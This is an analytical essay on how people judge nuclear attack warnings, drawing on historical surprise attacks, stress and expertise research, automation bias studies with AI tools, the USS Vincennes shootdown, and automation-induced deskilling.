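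The closest parallel is from 7 December 1941, when Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Almost an hour earlier, two US Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, had detected the planes by radar from Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu. Their shift ended at 7 a.m., but they left the set on because their truck to breakfast had not arrived and Elliott, who was new, needed practice.

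At 7:02 Lockard and Elliott picked up an echo about 136 miles away. Lockard first suspected a fault, according to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, but he checked the set and found nothing wrong. It was the largest group of aircraft he had ever seen on the screen. Elliott wanted to report it, but Lockard thought their work had finished at seven, and seven or eight minutes passed before they called, according to the Joint Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, given to Congress after the war. Nobody answered the direct line to the information center. On another line they reached a switchboard operator, who found the only officer there, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler.

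Tyler was a fighter pilot on his second shift at the center. In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, he admitted he had very little idea of his duties. He told the privates not to worry and did not pass the report on. According to The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, a friend had told him that a local radio station played music nonstop to guide bombers in from the mainland, and he had heard it playing on his drive to work. The contact lay roughly in the direction of San Francisco, and according to the National Archives, a flight of American B-17 bombers was due that day.

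Tyler accepted that the radar had detected aircraft, but he was wrong about whose they were, so this was not the algorithm aversion that experimenters try to measure. A second type of sensor would not have corrected him, because it would have confirmed that aircraft were there. He needed to know how many bombers were coming and from which direction, and a phone call might have told him.

The privates had little power to change his mind. Lockard told him that the group looked unusually large, but testified that he and his partner argued only "as far as we thought was reasonably safe." They then tracked the aircraft to within about 20 miles of the island and took the log back to camp to show off how far away they had detected them.

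The museum writes that every board of inquiry cleared Tyler, but Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* quotes the Army board saying that the consequences of his action "should be imposed upon him." If he had believed the warning, the defenders would have had about 35 minutes, slightly more than the flight time of a missile from Russia. The extra time might not have helped much, since Tyler testified that nobody was standing by that morning.

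### Israel in October 1973

Israeli intelligence had much longer to recognize the attack that Egypt and Syria launched on 6 October 1973. More than 2,000 Israelis died in the war, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*.

The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put much of the blame on a theory that officers called "the conception." According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack Israel's airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. In the days before the war, military intelligence received many warnings and saw a build-up of unprecedented size. Its analysts thought the Syrian forces were there for defense and the Egyptian forces were taking part in an exercise. The day before the attack, they still rated the probability of war as "low" and even "lower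 than low."

The Israelis had some reason to expect an exercise. Egypt had held large drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. Eliyahu Zeira, the head of military intelligence, testified that an officer analyzing such a build-up for the fourth time would take it for a drill, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. But three drills are very little evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for small samples, adds one to the number of attacks so far and two to the number of build-ups, then divides the first by the second. That gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or a 20% chance that the next build-up is an attack. The rule ignores all other evidence, much of which pointed to war. Ashraf Marwan, a source for the spy agency Mossad, warned of war on 1 October and again on the night before the attack.

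The chief of staff, David Elazar, had also lost credibility after an earlier alert. Betts (1978) reports in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. When no war came in May, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, except that colleagues stopped believing a person rather than an alarm. Betts also cites the argument that a correct warning can look false afterwards, because an attacker who has lost surprise may call off the attack.

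Junior officers had even less influence. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that superiors reprimanded an intelligence officer who warned that Syria would attack.

Leaders were also reassured by the lack of warnings from a system that was switched off. Only Zeira could authorize certain secret "special means" of gathering intelligence. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), officers begged him to activate them, and he refused until the morning of the attack. Elazar and the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, thought the special means were already running and had found nothing useful. This was an omission error that better equipment would not have prevented.

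Zeira changed his mind early on 6 October and predicted that war would begin at 6 p.m. It began at about 2 p.m. Prime Minister Golda Meir had ordered full mobilization that morning, so the warning was very late but still of some use.

### Israel on 7 October 2023

Fifty years later, Hamas-led militants from Gaza killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostage. At the Nahal Oz base, young women serving as field observers monitored the border from a command center. Survivors have told journalists that in the months before the attack they reported Hamas fighters training near the fence, and that their superiors did not take the reports seriously. Because they gave these accounts after the attack, they are weaker evidence than the records of the two earlier cases. As of late 2025, the government had still not opened a national inquiry, according to the German broadcaster DW.

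The Israeli military's own investigation found a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas that went back decades and led senior officers to underestimate the group's abilities and intentions, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). DW reported that officers believed Hamas did not want war and that planners expected an invasion at no more than eight points on the border. The attackers used more than 60 points. An officer who is sure that the enemy does not want war can easily mistake fighters' rehearsals near the fence for routine training.

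Some warnings never reached the people who could have acted on them. The Jerusalem Post found that the top officers of Southern Command, which guards the Gaza border, had not heard some of the latest invasion warnings from a military intelligence member identified only as "V." Between 4:15 and 5:40 on the morning of the attack, the commander responded to suspicious signs by calling back his brigade commanders, but not the battalion commanders below them. At 6:29 the field observers reported people approaching the fence, according to Israel Hayom (2025), but the attack had already begun. Bob's *Damning IDF probe* reports that 53 soldiers died at the base, including 16 field observers.

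### Lost signals or unwilling leaders

In her classic 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, RAND Corporation researcher Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the Americans failed to see the signals amid the noise, as summarized in RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019). Noise here includes true but irrelevant reports and plausible evidence for something else, such as a flight of friendly bombers, though it is easy to see afterwards which reports mattered.

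The political scientist Richard Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to give them. His example from 1941 is Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion but thought he could prevent it by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures.

Better sensors and software that picks out the important reports both help if Wohlstetter is right, but a leader may dismiss even those reports if Betts is right.

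Opana fits Wohlstetter's account better than Betts's, because Tyler took the contact for ordinary friendly traffic and no leader heard about it in time to disbelieve it. The 1973 case is harder to assign, since analysts had the evidence and refused to believe it, much as Betts would expect, but the Agranat Commission mainly blamed military intelligence and found that Dayan had reasonably followed its advice. Betts therefore seems right about disbelief but too quick to blame political leaders for it. The two accounts are also closer than they first appear. Wohlstetter wrote in 1965 that the problem of warning was inseparable from the problem of decision, according to SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018).

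Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoids choosing between them by rating warnings separately on analysis, communication and leaders' willingness to listen. By these criteria, the 1973 failure was mostly in analysis, while in 2023 both analysis and communication failed.

All these accounts rely heavily on attacks that succeeded. Governments rarely investigate warnings that officers were right to ignore, so nobody knows how often disbelief was correct. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. "I was only wrong twice," he supposedly said. At one forecast a year, he would have been right about 96% of the time but would have missed both world wars.

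### Why curing disbelief brings more false alarms

In signal detection theory, an analyst who resolves to take warnings more seriously lowers the threshold for accepting them but does not gain sensitivity, the ability to tell true warnings from false ones. The analyst will therefore miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

| Share of attacks the analyst warns of | Attacks warned of | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
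|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 43 | 54% |
| 90% | 90 | 449 | 17% |
| 99% | 99 | 1,193 | 8% |

The analyst has to give 1,150 more false warnings to catch 49 more attacks. Commanders who receive that many may stop believing the analyst, as Elazar's colleagues stopped believing him after only one false warning, and it would then be the commanders who dismiss true warnings.

Changes in procedure can have the same drawback, because a rule that corrects one mistake may make the opposite mistake worse. Betts notes that in 1973 officials disregarded raw warning signs because these contradicted finished intelligence reports. A Senate committee found that in the Cyprus crisis a year later, decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw data.

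*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models warning as a choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. Waiting is also risky. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that planning around "unambiguous" warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. The American standard for warning of an attack on North America also uses the word "unambiguous."

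Copple's argument is convincing for precautions that a government can reverse. The Agranat Commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up about a week before the war and an extensive one on 5 October, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. He only had to believe that the chance of war was high enough to justify the expense. A nuclear launch is different because nobody can call the missiles back.

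### What disbelief would cost in a nuclear attack

A president who believes a warning can still decide not to launch before the warheads land, and use the remaining minutes to get bombers into the air, move leaders to safety and alert the submarines. A president who disbelieves the warning may take none of these precautions.

If the United States disbelieved a true warning, it could lose the bombers on the ground, many of the silo missiles and perhaps the president. It could probably still retaliate, because the submarines at sea would survive. The worst case is an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their communications, because submarines are of little use if nobody can send them an order. Protecting the chain of command is a better response to that risk than launching on a doubtful warning.

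A smaller nuclear state could lose much more. Suppose a country has 40 missiles at known sites and no submarines. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each missile independently, two survive on average, and there is a 13% chance that none do. The country's leader cannot count on being able to retaliate after waiting.

The difference matters when the evidence is strong but not conclusive. Suppose the American president considers a wrongful launch 1,000 times worse than wrongly waiting, while the smaller country's leader considers it only ten times worse. Under the threshold rule, the president needs 99.9% confidence to launch and the other leader needs 91%. In the earlier hypothetical crisis, two independent sensors gave 99% confidence, so the president would wait and the other leader would fire, with a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

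Even for the second leader, a launch would not stop the missiles already in the air. But doubt weakens deterrence more in this case, because an enemy that expects that leader to doubt a warning has a real chance of destroying the whole force.

### Is doubt the safer error?

When a president whose country has secure submarines is deciding whether to launch, wrongly doubting a warning is usually safer than wrongly believing it, because the president can still retaliate after an attack but cannot undo a launch.

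The best argument against doubting warnings is that an enemy can exploit the doubt. The Agranat Commission concluded that Egypt had used an exercise as cover for its surprise attack on Israel. A nuclear attacker might hold a series of harmless missile tests before a strike, or tamper with the warning computers so that a real detection looks like another fault. A crew that dismisses alarms out of habit would be easy to fool this way.

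Doubt about a warning is also a poor reason to skip easy precautions, though in a nuclear crisis these carry risk. An enemy that sees bombers taking off may think it is about to be attacked. Stalin was wrong to avoid every provocative measure in 1941, but a leader facing a nuclear power would have more reason to worry about provoking it.

The argument for doubting a warning is weaker for a state whose missiles might not survive an attack, especially in a crisis. Putting some of the missiles on submarines or mobile launchers would strengthen the argument, because the leader could wait for better evidence without risking the whole force.

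## Expert judgment under fear and deadlines of minutes

Even if a leader can safely wait, the warning crew has only about three minutes for its first judgment. Some experts, such as fire commanders and chess masters, often act within seconds and are usually right. Whether a warning crew or a president could do the same depends on how they learned to judge warnings and on how fear affects their judgment.

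### How experts decide fast

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. Klein had expected them to weigh at least two options each time. In about 80% of the decisions they compared nothing, because they saw what kind of fire it was and knew what to do. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. It has four steps:

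1. The commander recognizes the situation as a familiar type.
2. Recognition brings to mind which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
3. If events do not go as expected, the commander looks again and tries to find an explanation that fits.
4. Before acting, the commander imagines carrying out the usual response. If it would work, the commander goes ahead. Otherwise, the commander changes it or moves on to the next idea.

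In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house with what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He ordered everyone out without knowing why. The fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards.

The method is fast because people consider one option at a time and take the first that works. But if they misread the situation, they will choose the wrong response. In 1941, Lieutenant Tyler mistook the aircraft detected by the Opana radar for friendly bombers, and the usual response to friendly bombers was to do nothing.

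### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two requirements for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and chess largely meet both requirements, while long-range political forecasting meets neither. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound, because people without real skill can feel just as sure as experts.

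Recognizing a nuclear attack fails both tests. Nobody has ever seen a real one on a warning display, so nobody knows which cues reliably go with it. Feedback doesn't help either, because a crew that always answered "no attack" would so far have been right every time. Exercises simulate attacks as their designers imagine them, but a real enemy would try to do something else.

Other parts of the job come much closer to meeting the conditions. Crews assess real launches almost every day and can often find out what they were. An experienced operator's feeling that a track does not move like a missile therefore deserves some weight, though the same operator's feeling that Russia would never attack on a quiet day deserves much less. Kahneman and Klein called this fractionated expertise, meaning that professionals can have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others. Presidents have hardly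 any practice at judging either missile tracks or Russian intentions.

### What fear does to thinking

Researchers usually create stress by making people do mental arithmetic in front of unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water. In a meta-analysis of many such experiments, Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) found fairly small effects. Stress reduced working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, by about 0.2 standard deviations, which means that the average stressed person does worse than about 58% of unstressed people. It reduced cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Stress also made people worse at ignoring distractions, but better at holding back automatic responses.

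The loss of flexibility is probably the most worrying of these for a warning crew, because it would make a first impression harder to abandon in Klein's third step. An experiment by Giora Keinan (1987) is consistent with this. Students who expected electric shocks often answered multiple-choice problems before looking at all the options, and they scanned the options less systematically.

Fear can also narrow attention. Weltman, Smith and Egstrom (1971) put people in a sealed chamber and told them that the pressure was rising as it would on a 60-foot dive, although it never changed. The participants did their main task as well as before but noticed fewer lights at the edge of their vision. A frightened officer in a warning center might similarly fail to notice that a second sensor has detected nothing.

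Studies have found conflicting effects of stress on risk-taking. Starcke and Brand's 2012 review concluded that how stress changes decisions depends on the task. Their 2016 meta-analysis of 32 studies found that stress increased risk-taking and reward-seeking by about 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy and close to zero in the others. Porcelli and Delgado (2009) found that stress made people more cautious about possible gains and more willing to gamble over possible losses, while Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2016) found no effect on risky choices about money.

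Even a reliable finding about losses would not predict what a president would do, because a frightened person who wants to gamble could either launch or wait. Launching is a gamble that the warning is true, and waiting is a gamble that it is false or that the country can absorb the attack.

Laboratory stress is also far milder than the fear of dying within half an hour. US military survival training comes closer, because instructors imprison and interrogate the soldiers who take it. Morgan and colleagues (2004) asked soldiers to pick their interrogators out of a live line-up a day after their release. Only 30% identified an interrogator who had been physically rough with them, compared with 62% for one who had not. This effect is much larger than most laboratory studies find. But the study tested memory for faces, and the soldiers were also hungry and exhausted.

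Expertise may partly protect judgment from time pressure. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) found that strong chess players' moves got hardly any worse in speed games, while weaker players' moves got clearly worse. However, Chabris and Hearst (2003) found that even grandmasters made more serious mistakes in faster games. Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, so any protection expertise gives chess players is probably more than a nuclear crew could expect.

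### Trading accuracy for speed

Psychologists often describe fast choices with the drift-diffusion model. In it, a person collects noisy evidence for one of two answers until the total reaches a boundary, then gives that answer. The drift, v, is how quickly the evidence favors the correct answer. The boundary, a, is how much evidence the person requires. If the noise has a standard size of 1 and the person starts midway between the two answers,

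error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av))

The average decision time in the same model is (a/v) × tanh(av). Someone in a hurry lowers the boundary, a, and so decides faster but makes more errors.

| | Boundary (a) | Drift (v) | Errors | Average time, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Hurried, but with clearer evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 12% | 0.19 |

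Halving the boundary (the amount of evidence required before deciding) more than doubles the error rate. Then doubling the drift (the average rate at which evidence accumulates) brings the error rate back to 12%, so clearer evidence can make up for a shorter deadline.

Expecting an attack can be sensible in a crisis, but it makes a false alarm much easier to believe. Suppose the careful person starts halfway to the boundary for deciding "attack". The chance of wrongly deciding that there is an attack when there is none rises from 12% to 36%, while the chance of missing a real attack falls from 12% to 3%.

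The model is only an analogy for nuclear warning. Researchers fit it to hundreds of simple choices that one person makes, usually in a second or two each, whereas missile evidence arrives in a few large pieces, first from satellites and perhaps ten minutes later from radar, and several people assess it. The analogy fails completely when there is a shared fault. If a bad chip keeps producing false missile reports, the evidence drifts steadily toward the wrong answer, and watching the same screen for longer only makes people more confident in it.

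### Pathologists against the clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert answered correctly without the AI but switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice from the AI. An answer was correct if it put the share of tumor cells on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

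| With the AI's advice | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 19 of 280 estimates (7%) | 19 of 280 estimates (7%) |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 percentage points | 27.8 percentage points |
| Average error in all cases | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = copied) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Experts did not fall for wrong advice more often under the deadline, but their errors were larger when they did. The evidence for larger errors is weak, because it compares only 19 cases with 19 others and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. The increase in reliance is better supported, since it was statistically significant across all 28 people.

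Like the 3.9% for the West Point cadets, the 7% is a share of all estimates made with the AI, so it understates how persuasive wrong advice was. Experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes were for the worse. Even so, the AI reduced their average error from about 14 or 15 points without it to about 12.

An increase in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 would change only close decisions. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance of attack and a machine's estimate is 90%. With a reliance of 0.48, the leader's estimate rises to 48%, and with 0.54 it rises to 53%. That difference would change the decision of a leader who acts at 50%, but not of one who requires 91%.

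More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, but they had spent years looking at tumors, and warning crews cannot get that kind of experience with attacks. Making a routine estimate in ten seconds is also different from judging a possible attack in three minutes while fearing nuclear war. According to Rosbach and colleagues, some earlier studies of time pressure found that people relied on automation more when they were rushed, and others found that they relied on it less.

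### Can faster software buy time?

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) doubt that software that detects launches sooner would give people longer to think and so reduce any errors that deadlines cause. Even a very accurate system could make a rare and catastrophic mistake, so people would still have to check its warnings. Machine-learning systems are also hard to understand, which makes checking slower. If the software saved two minutes and the extra checks took three, the leader would have one minute less to decide.

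That warning is fair, but whether checking uses up the time AI saves depends on the kind of check. Staff already telephone the sensor sites to confirm an alarm, and that call would take no longer if AI had raised the alarm. The time saved would be lost mainly if officers felt they had to work out why the software had produced its result.

Amoroso and colleagues point out that people under a deadline tend to accept whatever comes to mind first. Kahneman described a habit of treating the information in view as all there is. A leader who sees a warning and has only minutes to decide may never ask which sensors have not reported yet.

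### The USS Vincennes

In 1988 a trained crew with modern equipment, afraid for their lives, made the wrong decision in a few minutes. On the morning of 3 July, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and flew toward the ship. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

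The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, could compare the recordings with the crew's reports.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| **Height** | Climbing, to more than 12,000 feet | Descending toward the ship |
| **Speed** | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| **Identification signal** | Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
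| **Type** | Left to the crew to judge | An F-14 fighter |

The Mode II signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had flown on. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, but most were sent on a military frequency that it could not receive.

Fogarty's investigators thought that stress and expectation had distorted what the crew saw. Intelligence reports had warned that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, the crew seem to have fitted later information to that label. A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, was tracking the same airliner but was not in the gun battle. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The *Sides* is the closest thing the case has to a control group, though the airliner was not flying toward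 it.

Critics of the display offer another explanation. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. Crew members had to read it as a number on a small display, and no display showed whether the altitude was rising or falling, so they had to compare readings from memory. The system had also changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and then given the old number to a descending military aircraft about 110 miles away, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have heard about the wrong aircraft.

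Klein himself put much of the blame on the information Rogers received. He thought Rogers had tried to imagine the aircraft as an airliner but could not explain why an airliner would dive at a warship. If so, Rogers did follow Klein's third step, but false reports that the aircraft was diving misled him.

The *Vincennes* case is a poor example of algorithm aversion, although some treat it as people rejecting a correct machine. Nobody on the ship seems to have knowingly turned down good advice. Aegis had the right altitude and the crew acted on a wrong one, but the men who reported a descent believed they were reading it from their displays. Aegis also did not identify the aircraft as an airliner.

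Expectation and poor design probably combined to cause the errors. A display that requires mental arithmetic is hardest to use when stress has reduced working memory. Bad design alone might have produced errors in both directions, but the mistaken reports of height, speed and signal all pointed toward an attack, which suggests that expectation played a part. However, the crew heard one another's reports over headsets, so the errors were not independent.

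The crew also knew the risks of holding fire. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy removed the *Stark*'s captain from command. A president would not be defending a single ship, and could survive a decision to wait. But like Rogers, a president would decide from spoken reports and would have no easy way to find out if the screens showed something else.

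### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation of the president's decision called *The Nuclear Biscuit*. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran their studies from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington.

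*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual-reality simulation in which the player is the president. An alarm sounds, and a military officer leads the player to a secure room with a clock counting down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command says that the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the clock runs out. The player then sees three recommended attacks, the smallest of which would cause five to 15 million casualties. A player who hesitates hears, "Mr. President, I need your guidance!"

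Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be a false alarm. Kütt described a higher proportion in an earlier account, ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, saying that the great majority had so far picked one of the three attacks and that "only very few decided not to respond."

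Weiner and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as US nuclear policy assumes. The study is better evidence than a questionnaire because the players had to decide under a time limit while other people pressed them. It is still weak evidence of how much the time limit affected their decisions, because it did not compare them with players who had an hour to decide.

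The script may also have pushed people toward launching. In simulations by Montoya and Kemp, about 100 American silo missiles survived even the largest attack, so the claim that all of them would be lost is probably too strong. Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons and helped design the VR simulation, called the experience credible in *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*. Real officers might well press a president in this way, since former commanders have described the same pressure in exercises. But a player who launches may be responding to the script as much as to the warning. The transcripts of play and interviews that Weiner and Kütt deposited in a research archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) could help others separate the two effects.

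### What is on the menu

The three options recommended in the simulation were all attacks and did not include waiting. Weiner later tested whether leaving out that kind of option affects decisions. In a survey experiment reported in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people decided against launching when "don't launch" was on the list than when they saw only strikes with different death tolls. Many of the people swayed by the added option would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner thinks such people wanted to refuse but did not have the presence of mind to ask for an option they weren't offered. They may also have assumed they had to choose a strike because they were taking a survey, which a president would be less likely to assume.

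The list of options also affected people who had no reason to fear an attack. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 Americans for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) use one of that study's experiments to argue that AI could help to start a nuclear war without ever recommending a strike. Participants in the experiment imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but which a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, saving the lives of American troops.

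| What participants saw | Result |
|---|---|
| Only a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians | 31.6% supported it |
| Only a strike that would kill 2 million civilians | 27.6% supported it |
| Both strikes side by side | 5.1% chose the larger one, and 40% chose one or the other |

Support for a strike fell by only four percentage points when the death toll was twenty times higher. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. When people saw both strikes together, the larger one looked terrible, but more people found the smaller one acceptable.

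Numbing could lower the certainty a leader requires before launching, because a wrongful launch seems less harmful if millions of foreign deaths feel like a statistic. It might also make the deaths from an incoming attack feel less real, but launching would not prevent most of those deaths.

Slovic and Lin conclude that giving leaders more accurate information will not be enough. The survey supports this, because participants had exact death tolls and still hardly distinguished between them. Slovic and Lin also expect AI to deliver warnings and interpretations faster than people can absorb them, but the survey did not test this, since it involved no AI, deadline or incoming missiles.

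In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format, which would take very little effort. This could stop a president who would rather wait but, under time pressure and with a general asking for an answer, does not think of it, though it would not stop one who is convinced that the attack is real and wants to answer it at once.

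## How automation erodes the skill of reading raw data

A president who chooses to pause and verify needs officers who can check the warning against what the sensors detected. Automation can gradually erode that ability. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem, mainly in industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She argued that operators lose their skills while the machine is working well because they don't practice them. They also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is harder than the normal work.

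People who only supervise an automated system lose skill and situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is going on right now. Researchers call this out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to act lacks that feel. Manual skill fades too, and an operator who is out of practice may be unable to tell whether the plant is misbehaving or he has misjudged his own adjustment.

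Third, people lose their knowledge of how the system behaves, which they need to recognize a wrong output. They learn it by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, and that their successors would never learn the same skills.

Manual skill matters least in missile warning, because officers have nothing to steer. They need to know which tests are due and which sensors have been malfunctioning, and they need to know enough to recognize when a track doesn't look like a missile.

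### Experiments on taking over from a machine

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system, a program that gives advice by following rules, to help with a navigation task, and then made the system fail. After the failure, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness mainly because they had shifted from working things out to passively receiving answers.

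In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently two things rise or fall together. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51 on average, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34, from nine). It also went with lower situation awareness (−0.29, from 11). These correlations do not measure how large the effects were, and the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

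The trade-off looked much steeper when the automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In those six experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them seem to have measured that performance. The result is therefore weak evidence that, in missile warning, software that recommends a response is riskier than software that only assesses whether an attack is under way.

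Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, and a warning network is complex. The experiments also tested how people recover from an obvious breakdown. When a warning computer shows missiles that aren't there, it is still running, so the crew first has to notice that it is wrong.

### Airline pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots on both kinds of task in a simulator with parts of the automation removed. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

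The pilots could still fly by hand. Using only the basic instruments, they strayed off course on one of 48 arrival legs, compared with none on autopilot. Yet only two of the 16 said they sometimes practiced flying that way.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacon, which none of them had practiced recently. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging the point where a pilot must give up a landing if the runway is not in sight. Three went below the minimum safe height on the approach. Only one completed the procedure without a significant error.

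The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the alerts that would have reported the failures.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their assigned height |
| Pilot's heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their assigned heading |
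| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not look at a working altimeter or heading indicator elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed test, a single blockage had made every indicator wrong in the same way, so comparing them could not reveal the true speed. A common-cause error like this can also fool a warning crew.

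Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before their years with automation or compare them with pilots who had flown without it, so the results show which skills were weak but not how much of the weakness came from automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Watching the automation closely may preserve the skill, as Casner and colleagues suggest, or attentive people may be better navigators.

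### Doctors after working with AI

A before-and-after comparison from Poland seemed to show skill fading within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four clinics that had introduced AI software for spotting growths in the bowel. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In roughly the three months after, when the software was on some days and off others, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

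Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried because they were busier, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, though they could not adjust for every other difference between the periods.

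The examinations done with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced. If doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with AI should not have fallen. Either the software had made them less careful even while they were using it, or the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

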